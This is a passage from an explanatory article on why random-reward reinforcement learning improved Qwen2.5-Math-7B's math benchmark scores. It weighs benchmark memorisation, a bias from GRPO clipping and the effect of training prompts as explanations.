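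The new weights in layers 18–22 are not sufficient on their own to produce the improvement either. When Yan and colleagues kept the new weights only in those layers and restored the original weights in all the others, accuracy on the MinervaMath questions was 46%, below the original model's 50%.

They also tried to suppress retrieval while the model was answering. When a simple classifier at layer 19 judged that a question was likely to trigger a memorised answer, the software halved the activity of 50 selected neurons. The classifier flagged 79 of 128 MATH-500 questions that had changed from wrong to right, and the model then got 19 of the 128 wrong. It flagged no questions from AIME 2025 or LiveMathBench, so accuracy there could not change. The classifier therefore distinguishes the benchmarks well, but the other 109 MATH-500 answers stayed correct. Either the suppression was too weak or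 most of those answers did not depend on the selected neurons.

### Explanations that do not need contamination

In the February 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues give a different explanation for how random rewards can have any effect. They attribute it to clipping, a safeguard in GRPO that limits how far a token's probability can move in one round of updates. A common limit is 20% in either direction.

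Wu and colleagues explain the resulting bias with a token that has a probability of 0.85, for which the clipping limits are 0.68 and 1.02. If the probability falls below 0.68, clipping blocks further downward pushes but still allows upward ones. Clipping would block upward pushes and allow downward ones only above 1.02, which no probability can reach. Random pushes therefore tend to make probable tokens more probable. A token with a probability of 0.5 has no such advantage, because its limits are 0.4 and 0.6 and its probability can reach both.

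This bias could strengthen a memorised answer or a general habit such as code reasoning, as long as the model already assigns it a high probability. Clipping and contamination are therefore compatible explanations, since the model's earlier training would determine what clipping strengthens.

Chen and colleagues dispute the role of clipping. They calculated that its bias is too small to be a useful learning signal, although clipping does make the model's outputs less varied. They also found gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models, and propose that a model's initial strength helps determine whether it benefits. QwQ comes from the same developer as Qwen, so the Llama result is stronger evidence against contamination as the only cause. However, the Llama result conflicts with the earlier experiments, in which Llama gained little or became worse.

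Yan and colleagues' own results are also consistent with another cause. Accuracy on LiveMathBench rose slightly after training with meaningless rewards, and the model improved on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. The researchers attribute this to better formatting and to abilities the model already had.

Later experiments suggest that the training prompts matter too. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained an OLMo 2 model with random rewards on prompts made of random tokens. The results differed sharply depending on whether an instruction to solve a maths problem preceded the tokens, and Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B showed the same pattern. The random tokens could not have prompted recall of any benchmark question, so the instruction must have been enough to elicit behaviour that training could then reinforce. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning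 Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) used small artificial tasks and found that random rewards on a broad range of prompts made outputs more random and destroyed the model's abilities.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, considers the cause of the gains an open question because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models. The completion test leaves little doubt that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had memorised many of the MATH-500 questions. It is still unknown how many of the 21.4 points came from this memorisation, because no experiment has pretrained two otherwise identical models, one with the benchmark and one without, and then given both random rewards.
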